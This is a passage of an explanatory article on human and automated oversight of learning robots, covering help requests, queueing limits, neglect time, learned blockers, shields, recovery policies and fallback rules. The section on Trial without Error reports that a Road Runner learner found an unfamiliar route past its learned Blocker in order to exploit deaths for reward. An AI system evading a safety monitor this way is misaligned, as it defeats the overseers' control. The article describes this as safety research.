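| Area explored (m²) | 569 | 596 | 678 |
| Calls per session | – | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Calls that led to help and further progress | – | 47% | 63% |
| Workload score (lower is better) | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |

The robot covered more ground with fewer interruptions, and people found the work less demanding. They said the calls were most useful when they were focused on the other task. Still, more than a third of the learned calls led to no help or no measurable progress.

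During training, the designers rewarded an unanswered call if the robot stayed stuck, because it had been right to ask, and penalized the call if the robot got going again by itself. If every unanswered call had counted as a failure, a robot with an inattentive supervisor could have learned to stop calling. The simulated users in this research always responded at once, so Jiang and colleagues did not test how well the scoring works when people ignore calls.

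### Staying calibrated when answers come irregularly

A robot's estimate of its own uncertainty can go out of date. Suppose an owner who has always stacked plates on the left starts wanting them on the right. The robot has many consistent examples of the old way, so copies of its policy will all choose the left, and the robot won't ask for attention.

In *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* (2024), Zhao and colleagues address this by checking the robot's confidence against the expert's actions. The robot puts a band around its predicted action, meant to contain what the expert would do a chosen share of the time, such as 90%. It widens the band when the expert's action falls outside and narrows it slightly when the action falls inside. Existing methods of this kind needed the expert's action at every step. The new one, called intermittent quantile tracking, allows for gaps:

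q_new = q + γ × (o / p) × (e − α)

Here q is the band's width and γ is the step size. The variable o is 1 if the expert supplied an action at this step and 0 if not, and p is the probability of getting one. The variable e is 1 if the expert's action fell outside the band and 0 if it fell inside, and α is the target miss rate, such as 0.1.

If the expert doesn't answer, o is 0 and the band doesn't change, so silence doesn't count as agreement. Dividing by p gives each answer more weight when answers are rare. With γ and α both at 0.1, an expert who always answers widens the band by 0.09 with each miss and narrows it by 0.01 with each hit. If she answers a fifth of the time, those changes grow to 0.45 and 0.05. On average, the band then moves as it would if she always answered, but in larger jumps.

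ConformalDAgger, the learning method built on this rule, has the robot ask for help when the band becomes wide. Zhao and colleagues tested it in simulation and on a seven-joint robot arm. When the expert changed how they did the task, the robot's uncertainty rose and it asked for more interventions than robots using earlier methods did. The extra requests were appropriate because what the robot had learned was now wrong, and they helped it learn the new behaviour faster.

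The correction depends on knowing p, the probability that the expert responds, which is difficult to estimate when she is distracted. Suppose 10% of her actions would fall outside the band. She responds to half of those cases, because something looks wrong, and to a tenth of the rest, so she responds 14% of the time overall. If the system uses 14% for every case, 36% of the answers it receives will fall outside the band instead of 10%. It will then widen the band and ask more often than it needs to. That error is fairly safe, but a supervisor who answers only the easy cases would cause the opposite error and make the robot overconfident.

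### How many robots can one person supervise?

If robots need help only occasionally, one person can look after several. But their requests will sometimes coincide, and then some robots have to wait. A standard model from queueing theory shows how quickly the waits grow.

Suppose each robot works for ten minutes on average before it needs help, and helping it takes one minute on average, including the time to switch to it. Both times vary at random (following exponential distributions), and the supervisor always responds as soon as she is free. When a robot asks for help, the average number of robots already waiting or getting help is the same as in a fleet with one robot fewer. Calling that number K for a fleet of N robots gives

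wait(N) = K(N − 1) × 1 minute

K(N) = N × (wait(N) + 1) / (wait(N) + 11)

Starting from K(0) = 0, a single robot never waits, and K(1) is 1/11, or 0.09. In a fleet of two, each robot therefore waits 0.09 minutes, or about five seconds. Continuing in the same way gives these figures:

| Robots | Supervisor's time spent helping | Average wait for help | Time each robot spends working |
|---|---|---|---|
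| 1 | 9% | None | 91% |
| 5 | 44% | 28 seconds | 87% |
| 10 | 79% | 1 minute 44 seconds | 79% |
| 15 | 96% | 4 minutes 34 seconds | 64% |
| 20 | Almost 100% | 9 minutes | 50% |

Doubling the fleet from ten to twenty makes the average wait about five times longer. Going from fifteen robots to twenty raises the number working at any moment only from about 9.6 to about 10. Reducing the number of requests helps much more than adding robots. If each of the twenty robots needed help every 20 minutes instead of every 10, the average wait would fall from nine minutes to under three.

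The model also leaves out lapses in the supervisor's attention. If she steps away for five minutes while twelve robots are working, about five of them will have stopped by the time she returns. With a fleet this size, she has little time to catch up.

When several robots are waiting for attention, a person or a program must decide which goes first. In *Fleet-DAgger* (2022), Hoque, Chen and colleagues compared rules for assigning a limited group of people to a larger group of robots. Their own rule gives priority to robots that have broken a constraint, and also depends on how uncertain each robot is and how likely it is to fail. They judged the rules by return on human effort, roughly the fleet's total reward divided by the human time it used.

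With 100 simulated robots, the new rule achieved up to 8.8 times the return of the alternatives. The researchers also ran a physical test in which two people remotely supervised four arms pushing blocks. The results show that which robots get help matters a great deal, but a high return doesn't mean that the fleet is doing well. A fleet that earns 100 points with ten hours of help has a higher return than one that earns 150 with twenty, although the second gets more done. The ratio also doesn't account for harm unless the designers include it in the reward.

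### Twelve robots and two people

*HELP* (Zhai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats human involvement as the scarce resource in training robots, and measures success by how much a policy improves per unit of human labour and time. Two people supervise twelve robots. A floor operator walks among the robots, resets their tasks and presses a key on a portable keyboard when one needs help. A teleoperator stays in one place with a virtual-reality headset and takes control of whichever robot needs help. Skilled remote control can take weeks or months to learn, so the floor operator handles the resets to save the teleoperator's time.

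The system also learns from the robots' unsupervised work. A program called VLAC-CUT splits each recording into parts where the robot made progress, stood idle, caused a failure or recovered from one. The system trains only on the progress, the recoveries and the teleoperator's corrections. This avoids treating all uninterrupted work as good, though it depends on the program labelling the parts correctly.

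After one or two rounds of training, success rates on four laboratory tasks rose from 20–55% to 80–95%. Zhai and colleagues also compared their method with training on the same number of human corrections but without the selected recordings. Success rates improved 1.5 to 3 times as much with the recordings. That comparison supports using VLAC-CUT, but it doesn't test the staffing, because both versions used two people and twelve robots, and nobody compared that with using six people or one.

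HELP is also only partly robot-gated. A second program predicts when a robot needs a takeover, but the floor operator still watches the fleet. The program is trained on moments when she called for a takeover, as examples of robots that need help, and on moments from normal running, as examples of robots that don't. If she misses a robot in trouble, that moment can be included among the examples of normal running, so the program may learn to miss the same kinds of trouble it is supposed to catch when she doesn't.

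Watching twelve robots may be less monotonous than watching one. In the final round of one task, a robot took about 78 seconds per attempt and failed one time in ten, so a person watching only that robot would see a failure about every 13 minutes. With twelve such robots, they would see one about every 65 seconds, ignoring the time for resets. That is more often, on average, than the pointer skipped in Mackworth's Clock Test, where people's performance still declined. The floor operator also has to notice which of the twelve robots is failing, possibly while resetting another.

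## What keeps the robot safe if nobody responds?

A supervisor with twelve robots will sometimes answer a call late, or not at all if she has gone home. The robot's safety then depends on how long it can manage alone and on protections that work without her attention.

### How long can a robot be left alone?

Neglect tolerance measures how well a robot keeps working after its operator turns to something else. In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich plot a robot's effectiveness against the time since anyone last paid attention to it. The designer picks the lowest acceptable effectiveness, and the neglect time is how long the robot stays above it. Their example is a simple robot that drives in a given direction until it meets a tree or a rock, then waits. Its neglect time is roughly the time to the next obstacle, so it is shorter in more crowded landscapes.

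One way to measure neglect time is to put the robot in a random place, give it a random goal and time how long it keeps making progress. But people often step in sooner, for example because they can see the robot heading into a dead end. Olsen and Goodrich therefore suggest a second measure, in which timing also stops when the user gives a new instruction. This is more realistic, but it partly measures trust, because a user who distrusts the robot will interrupt it earlier.

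Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, forced people to neglect their robots. Forty students guided simulated robots through mazes. Whenever a student finished with a robot, the software locked them out of it for a set time and gave them a second robot or some arithmetic. Some students steered with a joystick, some gave one instruction per junction ("turn left at the next one"), and some set a series of waypoints. After 30 seconds without attention, the robots with waypoints were still working at about 40% of capacity, while the others had stopped or nearly stopped making progress. With a real robot in a condemned building, waypoints again held up better under neglect, but the robot performed better with junction-by-junction instructions while somebody was attending to it. The robot's estimate of its position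 was often wrong, so it didn't always go where the waypoints were meant to send it.

Neglect time also limits how many robots one person can run. If NT is the neglect time and IT is the time needed to get a robot working properly again, the limit, called fan-out, is

fan-out = NT / IT + 1

If a robot works for ten minutes and then needs one minute of help, the fan-out is 11. This is an upper bound because it assumes that no two robots need help at the same time. In the queueing example with the same two figures, robots in a fleet of ten already waited well over a minute and a half for help. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) reports that when Olsen and Wood had people direct simulated robots in a search task, the benefit of adding robots levelled off at about eight.

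Recent estimates for learning robots are more optimistic. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) measured how much help a single robot needed while practising four tasks. At that rate, one operator supervising ten such robots would spend between 8.5% and 30.8% of the time helping, depending on the task. Nobody has tested this with ten robots, and an average doesn't show how often several would need help at once. The proposed solution is to pause only the robot that needs help and let the others continue.

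Neglect time measures usefulness, though, and a useful robot can still be dangerous. The robot that stops at a tree is useless but harmless, while one that clears a table at full speed stays highly effective until it hits a glass. For a robot that is still learning, a measured neglect time also goes out of date, because the policy may change within hours of the measurement.

### Training a program to replace the supervisor

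If a supervisor can't watch for as long as a robot needs to practise, a program might learn to block dangerous actions as she would. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, tested this on three Atari video games, choosing one outcome in each to count as a catastrophe. They trained and protected the learner in three stages:

1. For 4.5 hours, one of the researchers watched every frame of a slowed-down game. When the learner proposed a catastrophic action, the researcher substituted a safe one, and the learner received a penalty.
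2. The team trained an image classifier, the Blocker, on the record of what the person had blocked and let through. They set it to block whenever in doubt, accepting some needless blocks to avoid missing a catastrophe.
3. The Blocker took over for the remaining 12 to 24 hours, with the game at full speed.

| Game | What counted as a catastrophe | Result with the Blocker |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | The paddle goes close to the bottom of the screen | No catastrophes |
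| Space Invaders | The player shoots its own defensive barriers | No catastrophes |
| Road Runner | The character dies on the first level | Deaths fell from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame |

Without oversight, learners caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. The Blocker didn't stop learners from playing well. In Pong, it worked on learners it hadn't been trained on, including one that the researchers had previously rewarded for causing catastrophes.

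For comparison, Saunders and colleagues trained learners that received the same penalties but were not blocked after the human phase. These learners kept causing catastrophes at a low rate. In Pong the cause was forgetting. Even after the learner had mastered the game, its probability of choosing a catastrophic action fluctuated between one in a billion and 0.3 as training continued. It stopped trying such actions entirely only when the researchers switched off its learning and made it always take its top-rated action. A long clean record, which makes a supervisor relax, is therefore a poor reason to remove the protection from a robot that is still learning.

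Road Runner was harder because dying could earn the learner more points. If the character died at the right moment, it repeated part of the first level, where points were easier to collect than on the second. An early Blocker stopped the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the learner found another. It ran along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited there for the Coyote to kill it. The scene looked unlike the Blocker's training examples, and the death rate climbed almost to the level of a learner with no oversight. The learner had tried many things, and reward reinforced the ones that got past the Blocker.

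Saunders and colleagues then spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the labels of the 20,000 frames on which they had trained the Blocker. Retraining it on the corrected labels cut the death rate from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame. This improvement shows how much a Blocker depends on the attention of the person it imitates. If that person misses a dangerous action, the action is recorded as safe, just as it is under implicit approval.

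### The human time behind a Blocker

Saunders and colleagues estimate the human time needed to train a Blocker as

C = t × ρ × N

where t is the time a person takes over each observation, ρ is the number of observations for each catastrophe the learner attempts, and N is the number of catastrophes the Blocker needs as examples. In Pong, t was 0.8 seconds, ρ was 166 and N was 120, which comes to about 4.4 hours.

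ρ was low because the learner was incompetent. Once it had learned to avoid the bottom of the screen, ρ rose to about 100,000. If the researchers had started with a learner that already avoided it this well, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken about 110 days of continuous watching. The watcher would have seen an attempted catastrophe about once every 22 hours, whereas the skipped movements in Mackworth's Clock Test came every few minutes. In a larger game, *Montezuma's Revenge*, a learner might need 100 million frames just to reach every room with a ledge to fall off. Saunders and colleagues estimated that this would take a year or more of human time.

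One remedy they suggest is to have the learner seek out catastrophes early, which lowers ρ but requires a simulation or a place where nothing can break. Another is to let the person rest while the learner stays in familiar areas and call her back before it enters a new one. As in any robot-gated system, this prevents every catastrophe only if the program that calls her detects every new danger.

In these tests, a single action at the last moment could also prevent each catastrophe, as it could if a robot were about to push a cup off a table. A Blocker trained on last-moment rescues would probably allow mistakes that can't be fixed that way, such as stacking plates so badly that they fall ten minutes later.

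### Permitting only actions that are provably safe

A Blocker learns from examples, so it can miss a danger that looks new. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) introduced to robot learning the shield, which works from rules instead. The designer writes down in formal logic what must never happen and adds a simplified model of what each action might lead to. A program then treats safety as a game between the robot and its surroundings, and finds every situation from which the robot can avoid the forbidden outcome whatever the surroundings do next. The shield permits only actions certain to lead to one of those situations.

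The shield has to look ahead. A car heading for a cliff must start braking long before the edge, so the shield must keep it from reaching any point where braking would come too late. The shield can give the learner a list of permitted actions before each choice, or replace an unsafe choice after the learner makes it. Either way, the shield restricts the learner no more than the model requires.

In one experiment, a simulated car learned to drive clockwise round a block. Its shield took two seconds to compute, and the shield's only input was whether a wall was close and on which side. The shielded car never crashed and learned faster than an unshielded one, which was still crashing at the end of the simulation. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found a similar contrast in a small grid world with lava and a slippery floor. The unshielded learner collected a reasonable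 reward but kept falling into the lava throughout training, so its reward did not reflect how dangerous it was.

The guarantee holds regardless of what the supervisor does or how well the robot has learned, but only if the model is accurate. On the 48-square table, if each push moves the cup exactly one square, a shield has to forbid only the 28 pushes that send it over an edge. If the cup can slide two squares on a wet table, another 28 pushes become dangerous, and a shield built for a dry table will permit them all. Alshiekh and colleagues accept this dependence on a model as the main drawback of their approach. They argue that it is unavoidable, since a robot can't be kept from trying dangerous actions without some information about which actions are dangerous.

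*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that designers seldom know the relevant probabilities, so it lets them supply a range for each one or estimate the ranges from samples. The shield then protects against the worst case within those ranges. When the ranges come from samples, the guarantee holds with high confidence rather than certainty, and the shield becomes less restrictive as samples accumulate. For a household robot, the harder problem may be listing every outcome to forbid, since a shield that covers only broken cups won't keep the robot from scalding someone.

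### A second policy for getting out of trouble

*Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) removes the need for a model by having the robot learn what is dangerous. One policy, the task policy, is trained to maximize reward. When its proposed action is too risky, a second policy, the recovery policy, takes over and steers the robot back to safety.

The robot estimates risk much as Q-learning estimates reward, by passing information back from later states to earlier ones. If s′ is the next state and a′ the next action, the target for the risk of taking action a in state s is

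Q_risk(s, a) = c + (1 − c) × γ × Q_risk(s′, a′)

where c is 1 if the robot has violated a safety rule and 0 if not. With γ at 0.9, a state that breaks a rule has a risk of 1, an action that leads straight to it has a risk of 0.9, and one taken ten steps before it has a risk of about 0.35. If the estimate for a proposed action exceeds a threshold, the recovery policy acts instead.

To learn these estimates before practice starts, the robot needs examples of things going wrong. The researchers collected them on purpose, for instance by steering the robot towards the nearest obstacle. In one simulated task, the robot did well with only 1,000 recorded steps of this kind, but badly without this preparation.

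Thananjeyan and colleagues then tested the method on a surgical robot arm, which had to bring its tip within 2 mm of a target, guided by an overhead camera, without touching plastic obstacles. They report that the method's ratio of successes to collisions was about three times that of the next best method. But they ran each method only three times, and the ratio can rise without any fall in collisions if the robot succeeds more often. The protection also assumes that the risk estimate is right and that the recovery policy reduces the risk. The second assumption seems weaker. In most tasks, the recovery policy was already in control when a violation occurred, so the robot had detected the danger but failed to escape it. Thananjeyan and colleagues suggest that the robot could call a human at that point, but this would not help if the human is not paying attention.

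When the recovery policy replaces an action proposed by the task policy, Thananjeyan and colleagues still store the proposed action. Without this, the robot rarely completed its task, because nothing linked an unsafe proposal to its result. But a task policy trained on these records can learn to depend on the override, just as it can with a supervisor's rescues. Removing the recovery policy after training would therefore be a considerable risk.

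The risk estimate is least reliable in unfamiliar situations, which a learning robot often encounters. In *SEVI*, Shithil and Liu (2026) therefore have the robot estimate how much evidence it has for each prediction. The recovery policy takes over if the predicted risk is high or there is little evidence. This policy is trained beforehand on demonstrations in which a person uses remote control to recover the robot from near-failures. On two simulated tasks and a real arm learning to plug in a USB connector, Shithil and Liu report 13.4 to 57.1% fewer unsafe events than with earlier recovery methods. That is a useful gain, but many unsafe events remained, and they offer no guarantee of preventing them all.

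Caution about unfamiliar actions also hinders learning, since those are the ones the robot has yet to try. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) describes an extreme case in which the shield for a simulated one-legged robot intervened at every step. The robot stayed perfectly safe, but the learner never carried out an action of its own.

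### What should the robot do while it waits?

All these methods are meant to keep the robot from needing help. If it still needs help and nobody responds, it must have a fallback behaviour.

| Fallback | Works well when | Can go wrong when |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | The robot is holding nothing and blocking nothing | It is holding a hot pan or standing in a doorway |
| Return to a known state | The way back is clear and the last steps are reversible | The way back leads past a child, or the cup is already tipping |
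| Slow down | The danger comes from speed or force | The action itself is wrong, such as putting a plastic bowl in a hot oven |
| Continue with approved actions | The supervisor has approved something in this situation | The situation is unfamiliar, where AMPS goes back to exploring freely |

Stopping is the obvious default and a good one for a robot pushing cups, but it can be dangerous in other tasks. Suppose a robot is frying something when the oil starts to smoke, and it calls its owner, who is in the shower. If the robot freezes, the oil may catch fire. The safe response is to turn off the heat, cover the pan and only then stop. "Stop" is also ambiguous, because an arm that holds its position under power keeps its grip on a plate, while one that cuts the power may drop it. On a fast road, stopping can kill people. Both of the 2024 crashes involving Ford's hands-free system were collisions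 with stationary cars.

Slowing down gives a person more time to return, and an arm moving at half the speed has a quarter of the kinetic energy. Olsen and Goodrich point out that slowing down also lengthens a robot's neglect time without making the robot any better at its job. It is therefore a poor way to improve a robot's score, but it is reasonable when nobody is responding.

A recovery policy is meant to return a robot to a known state. AutoSERL, described by Liu and colleagues, uses a version of this to get a stuck arm moving again by replaying a segment of a successful demonstration. The segment has worked before, which suggests it is safe to repeat, provided nothing has since been put in the arm's path.

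The best fallback changes from moment to moment, so a robot should plan its fallbacks before starting a task, not after a call for help goes unanswered. As with the shield, before lifting a pan of hot oil, the robot should check that it will be able to put the pan down safely without help at every point along the way. If it won't, it should ask for attention before lifting the pan, while waiting still does no harm.

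### Two precedents from industry

Engineers outside robot learning have dealt with unresponsive people for decades. When someone has to work near a moving industrial robot, for instance to teach it a path, the international safety standard ISO 10218-1 calls for a three-position enabling switch. The robot can move only while the person holds the switch in its middle position. It stops if the person lets go or squeezes harder, because a frightened person may do either. In this mode the robot also has to move at no more than 250 mm per second.

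A dead man's switch reverses implicit approval, because the robot stops unless someone holds the switch. It detects grip rather than attention, so a distracted person can still keep the robot running. It also prevents the robot from practicing unattended, and it protects people only if stopping is safe, as it usually is for an arm bolted to a factory floor.

Cars can't make that assumption. UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane-keeping systems, which steer, brake and accelerate on motorways without needing the driver to watch the road. The driver must still be available to take over, and the regulation sets out what happens if they aren't:

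1. The car counts the driver as available only if at least two separate signs, such as blinking, a deliberate head movement or use of the controls, have confirmed it within the last 30 seconds.
2. Otherwise it warns the driver. If the warning goes on for 15 seconds, the car must issue a transition demand, which is a formal request to take over.
3. It must make the demand more insistent within four seconds.
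4. If the driver still hasn't taken over, the car begins a minimum-risk manoeuvre, but no sooner than ten seconds after the demand started, unless something has failed badly.
5. It switches on the hazard lights and slows to a standstill, normally braking no harder than 4 metres per second squared.

Amendments adopted in 2022 raised the permitted speed from 60 to 130 km/h. At the new limit, a car that used all the time allowed in the first two steps and then waited ten seconds would travel about 2 km with an unconscious driver before starting to slow down, and another 160 m before it stopped. The regulation can allow this because the car has to drive competently the whole time, which the test car in Tempe could not do.

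When the car can predict that it will reach a limit of what it can handle, such as the end of the motorway, it must ask the driver to take over early enough that it can stop before the limit if nobody responds. A learning robot usually can't do this, because it tends to ask for help when it is already in a situation it doesn't understand, and it may be unable to act competently for the next ten seconds. It could, however, follow the same sequence by asking for help, allowing a fixed time for an answer, and then carrying out a fallback it has practised. The car's fallback still leaves a stationary vehicle on a motorway, so the regulation reduces the risk without removing it.

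### Combining the protections

Real programmes use several protections because each has a known weakness. In AutoRT, which Google DeepMind described in 2024, up to 20 robots worked at once in office buildings, and the project collected 77,000 task attempts over seven months. A language model proposed tasks from a description of the robot's camera images. A written set of rules, which the team called a robot constitution, required the model to reject tasks involving people, animals, sharp objects or electrical appliances. During a task, the robot stopped automatically if the force on its joints passed a limit. A human supervisor also kept every active robot in sight and had a physical switch to turn it off.

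These layers cover different dangers. The constitution screens tasks, not movements, so "wipe the table" would pass even if the sponge were going to hit a glass. The force limit would detect a hard collision, but a light touch can tip a glass over. Preventing that falls to the supervisor, who is watching several robots for something that rarely happens. AutoRT is also an easier case than a robot that explores all night, because it gathered data mainly for later training and its robots weren't changing their own policies as they worked.

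The systems of 2026 rely more on software for protection. AutoSERL uses simple geometric rules to keep a practising arm safe, where earlier systems used extra hardware or a second robot as a teacher. SEVI learns to detect danger from signals such as excessive force, entry into a forbidden area or failures that a person has labelled. Both aim to reduce the need for a supervisor during practice, but neither could detect a kind of harm that its rules or examples don't cover.

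Adding safety layers helps less than it seems to if the layers fail together. Two independent checks that each miss one danger in ten will together miss one in a hundred. But if both use the same camera, and half of each check's misses happen because something is blocking the view, those misses coincide and the two checks together miss about one danger in twenty. A force sensor in the robot's wrist would add more protection than a third program using the same camera, even if the sensor were less accurate.
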